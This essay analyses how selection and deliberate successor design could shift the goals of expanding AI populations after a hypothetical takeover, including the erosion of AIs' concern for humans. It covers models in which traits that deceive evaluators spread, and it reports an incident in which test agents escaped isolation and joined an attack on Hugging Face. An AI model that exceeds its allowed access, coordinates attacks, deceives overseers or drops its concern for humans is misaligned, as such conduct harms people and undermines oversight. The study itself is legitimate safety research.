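# Selection pressures on the goals of expanding AI populations after takeover

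## What the question is and the background it needs

Natural selection changes a population when its members differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Since the 1990s, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether it would act on the goals of AI systems, and what would happen if such systems took control of the world from humans and then multiplied. Some fear that AIs whose goals make them grow faster would gradually replace the others, and that any concern for humans would disappear in the process.

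Suppose an AI has taken over and now runs a billion copies of itself. Nearly all of them care a little about humans and set aside some land and energy for them. One copy in a thousand cares slightly less, sets aside less, and uses what it saves to make more copies of itself. No one planned this difference, and the copies agree about almost everything else. They copy themselves for a million rounds, and each new copy resembles the one that made it. What determines which goals are common at the end?

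### Takeover, concern for humans and the wish to expand

Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world's resources and humans can no longer remove them. An AI has residual concern for humans if its goals give a small weight to human survival or welfare, enough for it to devote a few resources to them. An AI with an expansionist goal values growth, copying or resources for their own sake.

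Almost any AI in this position would want resources. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems may develop incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. An AI that wants to prove theorems needs computers, and an AI that wants humans to thrive needs farmland and power stations. These AIs want resources as a means, whereas the expansionist wants them as an end, so it never reaches a point where it would rather use them for something else. The two kinds of AI may behave identically while both are still accumulating resources, but their behavior diverges when the first kind starts to use what it has gathered.

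In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang uses a model to show how that spending slows expansion. AI farmers grow hops or barley, trade with each other to brew beer, and divide the beer between humans and the expansion of their own farms. Some farms die each period, and a farmer's chance of taking over a vacant one is proportional to what it invested in expansion. A farmer that sends half its beer to humans therefore wins new farms at half the rate of one that sends nothing, as long as the others trade with both. The two farmers are equally competent and differ only in how they divide their beer.

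Takeover does not settle whether the AIs compete like this among themselves. They might hold power over humans jointly and still be rivals, or they might answer to one authority. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the second arrangement a singleton, which he defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could contain many minds, as in a democratic world republic or a population of very different agents that all enforce one moral code. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. The billion copies in the example form a singleton only if an authority over them could notice the less caring copies and hold them back, which their common origin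 does not guarantee.

### When natural selection operates

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 what a population needs for natural selection to occur. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies his three conditions to AIs:

1. Individuals vary in their traits. AI agents could differ in their goals, their models of the world and their ability to plan.
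2. Later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they come from. Developers can build a new AI by modifying an old one, and AIs can copy, design or imitate other AIs.
3. Different variants propagate at different rates.

None of these conditions refers to genes. Hendrycks points out that the second does not even require ordinary reproduction, since some similarity between one version and the next is enough. When that similarity extends to the traits in which individuals differ, biologists call the variation heritable. The third condition always depends on circumstances. In Lewontin's wording, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) quotes, types differ in survival and reproduction "in different environments". A goal that spreads quickly while empty territory is plentiful might spread slowly once every AI has neighbours.

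Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves descendants or gains resources, compared with other types. The definition includes resources because an AI can grow without multiplying, by running one larger mind on more hardware. The selection coefficient, written *s*, is the fraction by which one type's fitness falls short of another's. In an example from *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, pink-red beetles leave two-thirds as many offspring as purple-black ones. So *s* is one third (that text writes it with a minus sign), and the ratio of pink-red to purple-black beetles falls by a third each generation.

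For any number of types at once, the replicator equation gives the change in each type's share:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of type *i* in the population, $f_i$ is its fitness and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness. A type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the average, so it shrinks if the type's fitness is below average. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses a version for separate generations, in which a type's share after selection equals its old share times its fitness divided by the average.

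As fast-growing types spread, they raise the average growth rate, so a type that used to keep pace can start to fall behind without changing. The equation tracks shares of the population rather than absolute numbers. In an expanding population, the AIs that care about humans may grow more numerous every year while their share shrinks. Whether that is bad for humans depends on whether the other AIs leave them alone.

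The answer to the example depends on *s*, the disadvantage of the caring copies. In each round the ratio of less caring to caring copies grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If *s* is one in 100,000, a million rounds multiply the ratio by about 22,000, and the less caring copies go from 0.1 percent of the population to about 96 percent. If *s* is one in a million, the ratio grows by a factor of only 2.7 over the same period, and the less caring copies end at about 0.3 percent. If *s* is one in 10,000, the caring copies are gone. So a tenfold difference in a disadvantage that nobody would notice from one round to the next can determine whether the original goal nearly disappears or hardly declines. The calculation assumes that the disadvantage stays constant, that copying introduces no further changes and that no one intervenes, and each of these assumptions is open to dispute.

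The time a million rounds would take is just as uncertain. They would take more than 2,700 years at one round a day, but a little under two years at one a minute. Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could pass in a few minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime.

### Luck, and changes of mind

A population's goals can also change by chance, without any selection, which is called drift. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced drift in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, as a baseline for their study of competition. Each population had 20 agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before its task). Each round, the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents, so no agent had an advantage. Even so,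 after 25 rounds an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages were left (a lineage is an AI together with the copies and successors that descend from it).

Luck can undo much of the effect of selection in a group of 20, but it mostly averages out in a group of a billion. A rule of thumb from population genetics is that chance outweighs selection when the selective advantage *s* is less than about one divided by the population size. That size includes only the individuals that actually reproduce. If a handful of master versions spawn all the billion copies, the relevant population is the handful, and random drift could change its goals a lot in either direction.

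Luck also matters when a type is rare. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single newcomer with a small advantage *s* takes over a large population with a probability of only about 2*s*, because a few unlucky rounds at the start can wipe it out. A single copy that cares less, with an advantage of one part in 100,000, would nearly always vanish. The example began with a million such copies, so their advantage is fairly safe from chance.

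A deliberate change of mind is different again. Imagine that all billion copies read the same argument one afternoon and conclude that humans do not matter. Their concern is gone, yet no copy has outgrown any other. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that Harris derives in his review of the standard biological model, keeps this apart from selection. For any trait *z*, such as the strength of an AI's concern for humans, it gives the change in the population's average as

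$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar{f}},\, z\right) + \text{average change from parent to offspring}$$

The covariance term measures the effect of selection. If AIs with more concern have lower fitness, the covariance is negative and selection lowers average concern. The remaining term covers changes between an individual and its successors, including copying errors, changes of mind and decisions to design successors with different values. The random-removal runs of Pilgrim and colleagues may show a change of this second kind. Their agents' arithmetic accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent although nothing rewarded it. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the experimenters could not rule out a bias in the model that rewrote the prompts.

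Real populations would probably mix these processes. In Chassang's simulation, each agent rewrites its own list of principles between rounds based on how things went, while the farms of less generous agents also expand faster. Chassang calls the outcome "selfish drift", using "drift" more loosely than we did above. We still distinguish the processes because they call for different precautions. Even if an AI and all its copies protected their goals perfectly against persuasion, error and tampering, the population would still shift if some copies had started out with slightly different goals and grew faster. Selection can happen without any AI wanting the result or knowing about it.

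### From Butler to the models of 2026

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would succeed humans as the dominant kind of creature on Earth. He expected them to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they needed humans to build, feed and repair them. He added that this dependence might end if machines ever learned to reproduce, and he closed by recommending that machines be destroyed. The modern argument began with space colonization. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) considered colonists who spread from star to star with no one to enforce property rights ahead of them. He concluded that selection may eventually determine how they behave at the frontier, because only those who keep up the highest sustainable speed stay there. Bostrom,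 who was developing the idea of a singleton that year, noted in a mailing-list message in November that Hanson's wasteful race was incompatible with one. His paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) then argued that unchecked evolution among digital minds could eliminate everything humans value. In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to the worry about space that a civilization with other goals could expand almost as fast as "Locusts", his name for a civilization that cares only about spreading, and pursue those goals afterwards. Hendrycks applied the argument to present-day AI development in 2023, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) listed selection pressures among seven risk factors in systems of many AIs. Formal models followed in 2026. Harris studies AIs that design their successors while humans allocate the computing power, and Lo and Zhao study AI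 lineages that may need humans to restore them after a breakdown. Chassang comes closest to the situation after a takeover, since he assumes that people have no control once they have written the agents' first principles.

### What the answer depends on

The outcome for the billion copies depends heavily on whether their goals vary heritably. Bostrom remarks that copies of a digital mind would be identical to the original, and if they stay identical, selection cannot change their goals. The outcome also depends on what competition rewards. It might reward raw growth, but Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour helping humans where AI lineages rely on humans for repair and humans direct that help to the AIs that have benefited them. A third factor is how much of a disadvantage concern for humans is. In the example, the difference between one part in 100,000 and one part in a million determined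 the result. Finally, someone may be able to stop the competition. Hanson (2008) argues that the goals and habits that prevail among our descendants depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom argues that a singleton could go further and deliberately reshape what counts as fitness for everyone under it.

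## Whether copies of an AI would differ in their goals and pass the differences on

In a hypothetical population of 100 AI agents, 90 have some concern for humans and leave an average of 1.0 descendants each in one round of copying. The other ten spend nothing on humans and leave an average of 1.1 each. If every descendant has its parent's goals, the next generation has 90 agents with concern for humans and 11 without, so the proportion with that concern falls from 90 percent to 89.1 percent. If all 100 agents had started with the same concern, the proportion would have stayed at 100 percent however fast they multiplied.

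The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, covers both cases. With the change from parent to offspring written out, it reads

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, z) + \mathrm{E}(f\,\Delta z)}{\bar{f}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for an agent with concern for humans and 0 for one without it, $f$ is the number of descendants an agent leaves, and $\bar{f}$ is the average of $f$. $\Delta z$ is the difference between an agent's $z$ and the average $z$ of its descendants, and E is the average over all parents.

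In the mixed population, $\bar{f}$ is 1.01. The covariance is the average of $fz$ minus the product of the averages of $f$ and $z$, or 0.9 − (1.01 × 0.9) = −0.009. The transmission term, $\mathrm{E}(f\,\Delta z)$, is zero because every descendant resembles its parent. Dividing −0.009 by 1.01 gives −0.0089, so the share falls from 0.9 to 0.891.

If 100 agents are identical, $z$ is the same for all of them, so its covariance with fitness is zero. Selection then can't change the population's goals, even if a few lucky agents get better hardware and leave fifty times as many descendants as the rest, because those descendants want the same things as everyone else. If the agents vary only slightly, selection has only a small effect. For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, the covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in fitness, where $p$ is the share of agents that have it. The difference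 in fitness that lowers the caring share by 0.9 percentage points in one round of the example would lower it by 2.4 points in an evenly split population.

The transmission term can matter as much as selection. If one in a hundred descendants of caring agents loses its concern, the term is −0.009, which lowers the caring share per round by as much as the uncaring agents' 10 percent growth advantage does. Now suppose instead that the ten uncaring agents were put off humans only by something they read that day, and that every new copy starts from the original file. Selection still contributes −0.009, but transmission contributes +0.11, and the next generation is 100 percent caring. The ten agents' faster growth makes no difference because their descendants do not inherit their lack of concern.

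The equation is true of any population as a matter of algebra. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed the claim that it is universal as a mere tautology, while the biologist Steven Frank counts the same feature as a strength. Both have a point about AI goals. The equation can be applied to AIs because it needs no assumptions about genes or bodies, but predicting whether AIs will vary, or how much faster the uncaring ones would grow, requires facts about the AIs themselves.

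### Copying errors

In living things, new variation begins with mistakes in copying DNA. Computers also make copying mistakes, but they can catch nearly all of them with a checksum, a short number computed from the whole contents of a file. Almost any change to the file changes this number. The machine that receives a copy computes the checksum again and compares it with the original's. If the two differ, it discards the copy and requests another.

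Suppose an AI consists of a trillion 16-bit numbers, and one bit in 10¹⁵ flips during copying. About 1.6 percent of copies would then contain an error, or 16 million in a population of a billion. A randomly damaged copy would have about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of passing a 256-bit checksum. Even if a billion agents copied themselves for a million rounds, the expected number of undetected errors would be far below 10⁻⁶⁰.

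Files can also become corrupted after copying, for instance when a disk fails or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. The AI can fix most of this damage by keeping several copies in different places, checking them from time to time, and replacing any that no longer match. Error-correcting codes add spare bits that let a machine locate and reverse small errors immediately. An error that survived these safeguards would probably not produce an agent with new and coherent goals. Changing one number in a trillion would usually have no noticeable effect, and the rare serious error would be more likely to break the agent than to turn it into a competent expansionist.

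All of these methods compare a file with the file it came from. If an agent has changed through learning, its file legitimately differs from the original and gets a new checksum, which then guarantees that its descendants receive the change intact. Accurate copying therefore removes copying errors as a source of variation but makes variation from other sources last longer. A tiny disadvantage can transform a population only if the difference between the types lasts for a great many rounds. Checksums preserve that difference, which copying errors would otherwise blur.

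### Learning, and what the descendants receive

Whether an AI agent passes on what it has learned to its copies depends on which parts of it are copied. A present-day language-model agent consists of weights (the numbers set by training), instructions, stored notes and the text it is currently working on. A copy made from a snapshot of the running agent keeps everything its parent learned, while a new agent started from the original weights with an empty memory keeps nothing its parent learned since it was started.

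Further training changes a copy's weights. A copy that runs a chip factory might train on the results of its own decisions, and if that training rewards production, the copy may come to value production a little more and human welfare a little less. Its descendants inherit the shift if they start from the retrained weights. They inherit it less reliably through distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an older model's outputs. Lo and Zhao write that lineages of AI models already replicate through deployment and distillation, and vary through training.

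Notes and instructions can also carry goals, without any change to the weights. In each run of Chassang's farming simulation, 100 farms begin with identical lists of principles, and the same language model makes all their decisions. Under the simplest list, farms are to return at least half of their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. After each round, each farm has a one-in-four chance of having one principle replaced by a new one based only on what just happened to that farm, and then it revises the whole list. When a farm wins a vacant plot, the new farm receives the winner's list, including the changes that came from the winner's experience.

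The instructions for revising tell the model to keep every existing principle unless it can merge some without losing information. Commitments to humans still weakened, acquired conditions or gave way to notes about growth and seed yields, on a list limited to ten principles of 50 words each. Chassang built the rewriting into the simulation and set its rate high to save time and money, so the result doesn't indicate how fast a real population would diverge. It does show that copies with identical weights can develop different goals.

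Concern for humans may also be easier to lose than to regain. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken, qualify or forget a principle about humans than to rediscover it once it is gone. A population could lose its concern through this imbalance alone, even if caring put agents at no disadvantage. If one caring agent in a hundred lost its concern each round and one uncaring agent in a thousand regained it, the caring share would settle at about 9 percent without any selection. However, Chassang notes that language models learn from text that discusses business ethics and charitable giving, so a lineage that had dropped the idea of helping humans could pick it up again.

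Specialization would produce more lasting differences. An AI that governs a planet has reason to train some copies to build spacecraft, others to defend territory and others to look after humans. If it makes new shipbuilders by copying the best existing one, they will also inherit whatever attitudes came with that shipbuilder's training. The AI would also copy some kinds of specialist far more often than others, because colonization requires a great many shipbuilders while a fixed human population needs only a fixed number of caretakers. The shipbuilders' attitudes would then become more common even if no shipbuilder wanted to multiply. If the AI instead trained every new specialist from the same general model, the differences would last only as long as each job.

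An agent's goals can also change because another AI edits them. A rival could break in and alter the weights or leave false instructions in the notes, and an ally could offer an upgrade with side effects. The descendants inherit the edit if it reaches something they receive, just as they inherit the effects of learning. But edits have a purpose behind them. An AI that rewrites its neighbor's goals to match its own gains something like a descendant without building one. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who discuss AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, distinguish populations whose breeding humans control from open "ecosystems" in which that control erodes. In the second kind, they argue, selfish replication reliably leads to parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They recommend treating variants of a model as genetic material, which fits the risk from retrained weights,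 since any stored variant can become the ancestor of a new population. (An AI could also design successors with different goals on purpose, and that changes the process enough to need separate treatment.)

Several AIs from different developers might take power together, each with its own weights, training history and attitude to humans. Their goals would then differ from the start, and each lineage would pass its goals on by copying itself accurately. Even if every lineage protected its goals perfectly, selection would still act between lineages.

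### Different behavior from the same model

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence that agents running on the same model can diverge. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending them to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 found a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and about 5 percent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also searched for records of agents that had used the board, and 1,074 of the 1,196 it retrieved came from the same research model. A difference between models therefore cannot explain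 most of the split between the agents that joined the attack and those that did not.

A difference in values probably does not explain most of it either. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. Many of the other agents may not have been running at the right time. The figures of 700 and 1,200 therefore overstate how much the agents disagreed. A better estimate is that a small minority of those present stayed out.

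Some agents reached opposite conclusions from similar evidence. One decided that the activity was malicious and should be avoided. Another recognized that the attack was outside its task but continued because its peers were doing it. The agents had different tasks and had read different things, which could be enough to change such a decision.

This was a difference in behavior, and nothing indicates that it was heritable. A new agent started from the same weights would have had no memory of the refusal. Lo and Zhao's model also separates behavior from what is inherited. Each agent takes one of two actions, such as helping humans or not, with some probability, and its descendants inherit only that probability. Two agents that help with a probability of 0.7 may act differently on a given day, but their descendants will all help with a probability of 0.7. Selection can change that probability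 only if some agents start with a different one.

### Memes

Goals can also spread between agents that already exist. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture, such as a tune or a belief, that passes from one mind to another as genes pass from parents to offspring. Among AIs, a meme could be an argument, a file of notes or a set of instructions that changes what its readers want. It can spread through a whole population without anyone copying an agent.

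In Chassang's reading of the Hugging Face incident, ideas clearly passed between agents, although the official reports do not suggest that agents made full copies of themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board handed its accumulated work to a newly started agent when its computing budget was running low. Chassang adds that this material included a mistaken belief about how the test was graded, and that later agents accepted it even though it came from an agent that was not their parent.

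Bacteria pass genes to their offspring, but they also exchange plasmids, small rings of DNA, with other bacteria, sometimes of different species. Resistance to antibiotics often spreads this way. Chassang uses the comparison to point out that a strategy or a worldview could move between AIs with no common ancestry. An idea that began in one lineage could therefore change the goals of another that had copied its own weights perfectly. Deleting the agent that started the idea would not be enough to stop it spreading, since the files that agent wrote might still be in circulation.

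When memes spread, Price's equation can attribute the change to either transmission or selection, depending on whether we count agents or ideas. Suppose that none of the 100 agents reproduces or dies, but the ten uncaring ones each persuade one caring agent to change its mind. The caring share falls from 90 to 80 percent. If we count agents, they all have the same fitness, so the whole fall goes in the transmission term. If we count ideas, the uncaring idea now has twice as many holders and the caring idea has a ninth fewer, so the whole fall is selection. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful for predicting what comes next because it focuses on what makes an idea catch on.

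An idea can spread among AIs even if it doesn't help its holders multiply. An AI might adopt a belief because it is well argued or because a trusted partner holds it. Concern for humans could spread this way even if AIs without it reproduce faster. In the first example, the uncaring agents grow from 10 to 11 in a round while the caring agents stay at 90. The caring agents would have to win over only about one in twelve of the uncaring ones each round to keep their share at 90 percent.

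### Whether an AI would forbid changes to its goals

An AI capable of taking over the world could presumably foresee all of this. If it cares about humans, it has a reason to make sure its copies keep caring about them, because copies that didn't would use the world's resources for something else. So it might forbid any learning that affects its goals. It could make every new agent from one master file, freeze the weights, erase notes at regular intervals and test any retrained copy before letting it multiply. If the rules worked, the copies would stay alike and selection would have no differences to act on.

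Safeguards against such changes would have to work very well. Suppose that in each round one agent in a population of a billion slips through, loses its concern and passes the loss on. Most of these deviants' lines would die out by chance, but new deviants would keep appearing. If lack of concern gives a 1 percent advantage in growth, their descendants would make up half the population after about 1,600 rounds. With an advantage of one part in 100,000, it would take roughly 900,000. A ban a thousand times tighter would let through one deviant every thousand rounds. By Haldane's rule, a deviant's chance of taking over is about twice its growth advantage, so one that succeeds would appear about every 50,000 rounds with the larger advantage and every 50 million with the smaller. These figures assume that nobody tracks down deviants after they appear.

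The usual reply to the objection is that such a ban would make the AI less adaptable. Current neural networks do not store goals separately from knowledge, so training that makes a copy better at mining asteroids can also change its goals, and the only certain way to prevent this is to forgo the training. Some learning also concerns the goals themselves. An AI that cares about humans may one day have to decide whether a person who has replaced most of their brain with electronics still counts as human, and it could get this badly wrong if it can never revise its understanding of "human". Rivals with separate origins that kept learning would also gradually outcompete such an AI.

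The disadvantage may be smaller than this suggests. One copy could learn while the others wait, and once it had passed its tests the whole population could switch to the new version together. But an unnoticed change of goals would then reach every copy at the same time, without any selection. Keeping the copies identical also exposes a lineage to other shared failures. Lo and Zhao start by observing that agents with the same weights and infrastructure can all break down at once. But in their model, agents that inherit the same probability of acting one way or another can still act differently, so a lineage can hedge against some dangers without letting its goals vary.

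Competition might also weaken the ban on changing goals. If every agent has the rule and copies it accurately, no agent can gain by dropping it, and the whole lineage bears any disadvantage the rule brings. But if lineages differ in how strictly they guard their goals, selection can act on that heritable difference. Lineages with looser rules would learn faster and, if learning helps them grow, would become more common. The population would then come to consist of the agents whose goals are easiest to change.

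## How selection changes when AIs design their successors

Mutations in DNA occur regardless of whether they help, and most are harmful or have no effect. A useful trait can spread only after the right mutation occurs by chance and its carriers multiply. An AI that designs its successor can instead choose what to change, including the successor's goals, make many changes at once, and test the result before deploying it.

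When AIs design their successors, variation can be much larger, since a successor may have little in common with its parent. There can also be no variation, if the parent builds only exact copies. The parent also partly decides what its successor inherits, because it can pass on what it has learned and leave out what it would rather not repeat. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected artificial organisms to evolve extremely fast for this reason. They wrote that reproduction under partly conscious control would have a "Lamarckian component", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

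In the Price equation a redesign counts as transmission, not selection, but selection acts on any differences in growth that result.

### A tree of possible programs

Biologists often picture evolution as a random walk on a landscape, where each point is a possible genotype and its height is that genotype's fitness. Mutations move offspring a short step in any direction, including back. Harris replaces the landscape with an infinite tree, where each point is a program and its branches lead to the programs it might design. A lineage can only move outward, because there are so many possible programs that returning to an old design by chance is practically impossible. One terabyte of memory could hold any of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs.

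The model needs two quantities. $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program *m*, if it designs a successor at all, designs program *n*. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing power that goes to the successors of *m*. The quantity of program *n* in the next generation is then

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

In Harris's model, humans set the fitnesses and the programs determine *Q*. After a takeover, humans would no longer hand out the computing power, but the theorems do not depend on who does. They require only that each program has a fixed fitness.

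Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise. If every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero. Even in biology, the fittest type does not always win. A type on a tall, narrow fitness peak may lose to a less fit type on a broad plateau, because mutations quickly push the fitter type's offspring off the peak. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect, known as survival of the flattest.

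What matters in the long run is how well a program's descendants do. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a lineage multiplies per generation over an unlimited future:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the size of the lineage *s* generations after it starts with one unit of program *n*. (Harris uses upper and lower bounds for lineages whose growth doesn't converge to a steady rate.) Suppose program A triples in its first generation, but its successors are poor designers whose lines only replace themselves from then on. Program B and all its descendants double every generation. After ten generations, A's lineage has 3 members and B's has 1,024. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2. Harris proves that a group of programs takes over the whole population if its long-run growth factor is higher than that of everything outside the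 group. He also proves that a descendant's lineage exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's.

Two conditions limit decline. Under the weaker one, every program has at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run average growth factor then can't fall below η times the highest fitness of any reachable program, although the population's fitness may still rise and fall forever. A program is reachable if some chain of designs leads to it from the starting program.

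The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and nearly every program ends up close to it. Suppose the best reachable program multiplies by 1.10 per generation and one successor in a hundred is a locked copy. Locked programs that multiply by more than 1.095 keep that growth rate forever. Any program outside this group either multiplies by 1.095 or less, or loses at least one successor in a hundred to the group, which leaves it at most 1.089 successors outside the group. The locked programs above 1.095 therefore come to make up nearly all of the population, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 1.10. If fitness has no upper limit,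 the argument fails, and large numbers of unfit programs can keep reappearing.

Harris applies the theorem to deception. He assumes that an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real ability and one from deceiving its human evaluators. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values. After a takeover there may be no human evaluators left to deceive, but the proof doesn't require the second trait to be deception. It could be a habit of seizing every vacant machine, even those the AI has no use for. Even if no AI wants the habit and no designer intended it, it spreads to its maximum if it helps a lineage grow.

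Concern for humans is a negative term in the same sum. The theorem therefore predicts that the resources devoted to humans will fall to the lowest level among reachable programs, which could be zero. But a program without this concern is reachable only if some parent would build it. Each parent's refusal to build it is a zero in Harris's *Q*, and if every parent refuses, selection cannot favour the program.

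The model leaves out many factors that might lead a parent to refuse or agree. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or merge their designs, and they cannot change how they design successors in response to what other lineages do.

### Three modes of evolution

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much design could speed up adaptation. Each agent in their model chooses between two actions. In each generation, the environment determines which action succeeds, and all the agents that chose it reproduce while the rest leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds in 60 percent of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60 percent of its members choose it. A lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time that choice failed.

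Lo and Zhao compare how quickly a population recovers under three modes of evolution after the first action's chance of success rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. At that point, one agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new best way, and the rest belong to a lineage that still follows the old one. In the Darwinian mode, behavior within each lineage is fixed, so the population improves only as the better-adapted lineage outgrows the other. In the Lamarckian mode, the lineage following the old behavior also learns and passes on what it has learned. In the agent-directed mode, that lineage first generates several variants of its behavior, choosing how many, then keeps the best one and learns.

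| Mode | Long-run rate of recovery | Average generations to recover 99 percent of the lost growth |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | $2\Delta$ | 145 |
| Lamarckian | $-2\ln(1-\lambda)$ | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | $-2\ln(1-\lambda) + 2G_n(\rho)$ | 6.2 |

The remaining loss of growth shrinks exponentially at this rate. Δ is the adapted lineage's initial growth advantage, about 0.081 per generation. λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that inherited learning closes each generation, here a tenth. $G_n(\rho)$ is the average gain from the best of *n* variants when each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ, here one half. Ten variants per generation would cut the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9.

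Most of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare lineage to become common. Each tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations, and if no one has the right behavior at the start, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation. The other modes don't depend on a minority that already has the right behavior. However, slow learning can be worse than none, because it makes the two lineages more alike and so weakens the selection that would otherwise have completed the adaptation. If inherited learning closes only 1 percent of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations. In this example, the Lamarckian mode has the higher long-run rate only if learning closes more than about 7.8 percent of the gap per generation.

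The ranking also relies on assumptions that favour design: every variant moves in the right direction, an outside evaluator always identifies the best one, and the ability to learn stays constant. The comparison counts generations, so it does not measure how long a round of design and testing takes. It also assumes that Darwinian agents cannot learn, although Hinton and Nowlan showed in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* that learning can greatly speed up evolution even when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. The figures are better evidence that design removes the wait for a useful variant to arise by chance than they are for any particular speed of improvement.

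Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage that steers towards the wrong target because its evaluator is mistaken. It reaches that target as quickly as it would the right one, and searching harder only gets it there sooner. Natural selection still favors actual growth, so the adapted lineage gradually replaces it. The calculation would be the same if the lineage chose its target because it cared about something besides growth. With an optimum of 60 percent and a target of 50 percent, the adapted lineage would grow from one in 10,000 to half the population in roughly 460 generations. With a target of 59 percent, it would take about 44,000. So a lineage can keep its own target indefinitely and still lose almost all of its share, but the loss may be very slow if the target is close to the optimum.

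### A parent that could build a faster successor

Suppose an AI mainly wants to map the stars and has a small concern for humans. It can grow a millionfold before it fills its territory, which will then last another million rounds. A faithful successor's lineage would grow by 10 percent a round. The AI has also found a design whose lineage would grow by 11.1 percent, but only because it cares half as much about humans. The AI rates a full territory under the faithful successor at 100 points, 99 for the maps and one for human welfare. It rates a full territory under the faster successor at 99.5, because it expects the same maps but only half a point for human welfare.

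If the parent has no rivals, it should refuse the faster successor. That successor would fill the territory after about 131 rounds instead of 145. The 14 extra rounds of mapping, out of a million, would add about a thousandth of a point, and the parent would give up half a point to get them.

The answer changes if another AI of the same size is already building the faster kind and the parent places no value on what that rival does with its land. If the parent refuses, its lineage will hold only about 22 percent of the territory by the time the two have filled it, which is worth 22 points. If it accepts, its lineage will hold half, worth just under 50. Even the humans do slightly better if it accepts, since half the concern on half the territory is worth 0.25 points to the parent, against 0.22 if it refuses. If the faster successor had no concern for humans at all, they would get nothing,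 yet a parent that mainly wanted maps would still accept, while one that put human survival above everything else would refuse.

If both AIs refused, each would get 50 points instead of 49.75. But each gains by accepting, regardless of what the other does, so refusal is unstable unless they can enforce an agreement. If they have the same goals, each counts the other's territory as well as its own, so neither has a reason to race.

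Suppose there are many such parents, and 999 in every 1,000 refuse. When the territory is full, the faster kind holds only about 0.4 percent of it. If borders are secure from then on, its share stops growing. If the lineages instead keep competing for vacated places and the faster kind keeps its 1 percent advantage, the other parents' refusals don't slow its spread, and it reaches half the population about 694 rounds after the start and 99 percent after about 1,160.

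Repeated offers are more dangerous. If one in a thousand of the remaining faithful parents accepts in every round, the faster kind holds about a quarter of the territory when the territory is full, and makes up half the population by round 227. The successors may also accept further offers. One that rates human welfare at half a point gives up only a quarter of a point the next time its concern halves, so it has less reason to refuse each time. After ten halvings, less than a thousandth of the original concern is left. A parent that wants to protect humans therefore has to consider what its successor would agree to, as well as what it would do.

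### Protecting goals and trading them away

Unlike animals, which cannot prevent mutations in their offspring, AIs that design their successors can resist selection by refusing to build any that would care less about humans. A lineage that cares about humans can also improve everything about its successors except their goals, and so make up for some of the growth it loses by caring. These are reasons to expect goals to last longer among AIs than a comparison with animals would suggest.

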